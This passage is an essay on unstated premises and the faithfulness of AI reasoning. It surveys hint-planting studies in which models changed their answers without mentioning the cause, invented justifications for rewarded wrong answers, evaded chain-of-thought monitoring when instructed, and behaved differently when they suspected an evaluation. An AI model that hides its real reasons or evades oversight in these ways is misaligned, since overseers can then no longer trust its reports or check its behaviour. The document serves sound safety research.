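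The proof also doesn't show that the arguer relied on *D*. Suppose a program completes the release argument with "This team wrote the program, and everything this team writes is safe." The solver will accept the argument because the added premise entails that the program is safe, even without the test results. A rule that deletes unused premises would then remove the only reason the tester gave, though a judge checking for completeness ought to notice. Someone can ask a human arguer what they relied on. A language model can also answer, but its written reasoning may not be what produced its conclusion.

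The manager benefits mainly from having a sentence to investigate, but the solver accepts either the premise about coverage or the associated conditional. A program would help more if it offered several versions of *D* and marked those that merely connect the premises to the conclusion, instead of stopping at the first version that works.

When a conclusion doesn't follow, a solver can also help by producing a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the release argument as the tester stated it, that case is one in which all 400 tests passed and something still goes wrong in use. From it, the manager learns what kind of failure to look for. But the case can't include two people saving at once unless somebody has already put simultaneous users into the formulas.

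## When the stated argument is not the model's real reason

Suppose the team rewrites its 400 tests so that they cover everything that can go wrong in use. Someone then asks an AI model whether the program is safe to release, and the model replies:

1. All 400 tests passed.
2. Anything that can go wrong in use would have made at least one of the 400 tests fail.
3. So the program is safe to release.

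Both premises are now true, so the argument is sound, and it has no missing premise. But the prompt also contains a note that the chief engineer thinks the program is safe. When someone deletes the note and asks again, the model answers that the program isn't safe. The note changed the model's answer, although the argument never mentions it.

The chief engineer's opinion is not an unstated premise, because the argument doesn't need it. Lines 1 and 2 would still prove line 3 even if the chief engineer thought the program was dangerous. Ennis distinguished the assumption an argument needs from the one its author used, and here the model used something the argument doesn't need. The negation test, argument maps and solvers can't find it, because they all start from the argument, which neither mentions the note nor depends on it.

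### Planting a hint

To find an unreported reason, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggestions, such as an expert's supposed opinion, changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to two models trained to reason at length before answering, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning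 that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they often made up justifications for the wrong answers instead. An opponent in a debate could expose the mistake that any such justification must contain, but would find no mistake in a sound argument for a right answer.

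Models may be least likely to mention the hints that lead to right answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve more models

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always suggested a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

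| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

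The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Young also classified the same answers by searching for telltale phrases and sending unclear cases to three other models. For the professor's opinion, this method put the rate at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the hint without admitting that it affected the answer, for example by writing "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arguing for B on other grounds.

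Chance may also have lowered some of the rates. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and an unsure model can change its answer by chance. When he only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, models switched to it 186 times. If chance explains those switches, it could also explain a similar number of the 650 in the table's first row. Excluding that many would raise the row's rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

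A debate judge normally reads a model's argument but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Young used a rough keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap: in 55.4% of 10,506 cases the reasoning referred to the hint and the answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. But he prompted the models to select exactly one answer, so some may have left out the hint because they were replying briefly.

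### Whether leaving out the hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a huge number of small calculations, and no readable explanation could list them all. An explanation may therefore leave out the hint and still describe part of what produced the answer.

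They tested this by giving each model a question without its hint, together with the reasoning the model had written when the hint was there. That reasoning didn't mention the hint, but it still made the hinted answer more likely when the hint had been a professor's opinion, with three small models and three sets of questions. The hint had therefore worked partly through the written reasoning. In the release example, the chief engineer's note might lead the model to write a case for safety, which might then make the answer "safe" more likely. The argument would be one of the model's real reasons, but the model would not have written it without the note.

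Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for one small model with groups of 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints placed in the question's data or in marks beside the answers, the chance hardly rose with larger groups, although it rose somewhat for a larger reasoning model.

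The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

A judge who reads only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The experiment supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the whole explanation false, but that doesn't help a judge who needs to know about the hint.

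Their automatic check for mentions was also poor. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged acknowledged the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the explanations that did. They repeated two of their other tests using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions didn't change.

### Predicting the next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for explanations. Five other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

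(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

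However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Not intervening when the numbers are equal is a respectable principle, and nothing in the first answer suggested that the model wasn't following it.

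These results may not extend to more open-ended questions. Mayne and colleagues' questions mostly listed a few facts about a person, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied models' mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. In that study, models' ordinary explanations didn't improve predictions. Training models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A decision about a release is probably more like the open-ended prompts.

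### What developers report

Developers still monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring reasoning may be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

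Confidence in monitoring models by reading their reasoning has since fallen. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

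The decline appeared when OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but OpenAI also reports decreases on its standard evaluations, in a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they write. Better base models solved more problems without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. Training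 may be able to restore some monitorability. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's output made three deliberately degraded models easier to monitor.

Reading a model's reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card for the test doesn't say how many records there were or explain the result. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible explanation can also make a suspicious action look innocent. In other tests Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise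 have missed.

### Whether the real reason matters

On one view, a judge needs only a sound argument. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a pattern and prove it later by a different route, and nobody rejects the proof for leaving out the guess. Barnes and Christiano noted that honest experts in a debate may also have to argue for a claim with reasons other than the ones that led them to it. A judge who rejected such arguments would penalise these experts. On this view, the manager should check the model's two premises and ignore the note.

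This works if the manager can check the premises herself. But suppose she reads three of the 400 test files and relies on the model's word that the rest cover everything. The value of its word then depends on what moved it. Say that half of all such programs are safe, and that without a note the model approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Its approval then raises the chance that a program is safe from 50% to

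0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If an encouraging note makes it approve 95% of the safe programs and 90% of the unsafe ones, its approval raises the chance only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 51%

The manager would read the same argument in both cases. Debate makes her rely less on the model's word by giving an opponent a reason to look for a missing test. But if the debaters can choose their own answers and both have read the note, they may agree that the program is safe. Assigning them opposite sides prevents such agreement.

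The other view is that an unreported reason matters because it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. If a later prompt contains the same encouraging note about a program with poor tests, a model that follows the tests will object, and one that follows the note will approve the release. Suspecting an evaluation could have a similar effect. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects an evaluation, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

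Barnes and Christiano's wider aim also supports this view. If a model recommends a plan because of its consequences, they want it to tell people what those consequences are. Suppose the model recommends the release because it predicts that the team will delete the old version afterwards. Its argument that the new program is safe could be sound, but a manager who knew about the deletion might reject the release.

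A manager who can verify a model's whole argument for a single release doesn't need to know what led the model to its conclusion. She does need to know if she wants to let it approve future releases without her. To find out, she could remove the chief engineer's note from the prompt and ask again, or keep the note and substitute a log with failed tests. Researchers know which hint to remove because they planted it, but her prompt may contain fifty emails, a deadline and her own hopeful wording. She could delete the emails one at a time, but if two of them each say that the program is safe, deleting only one may not change the model's answer.
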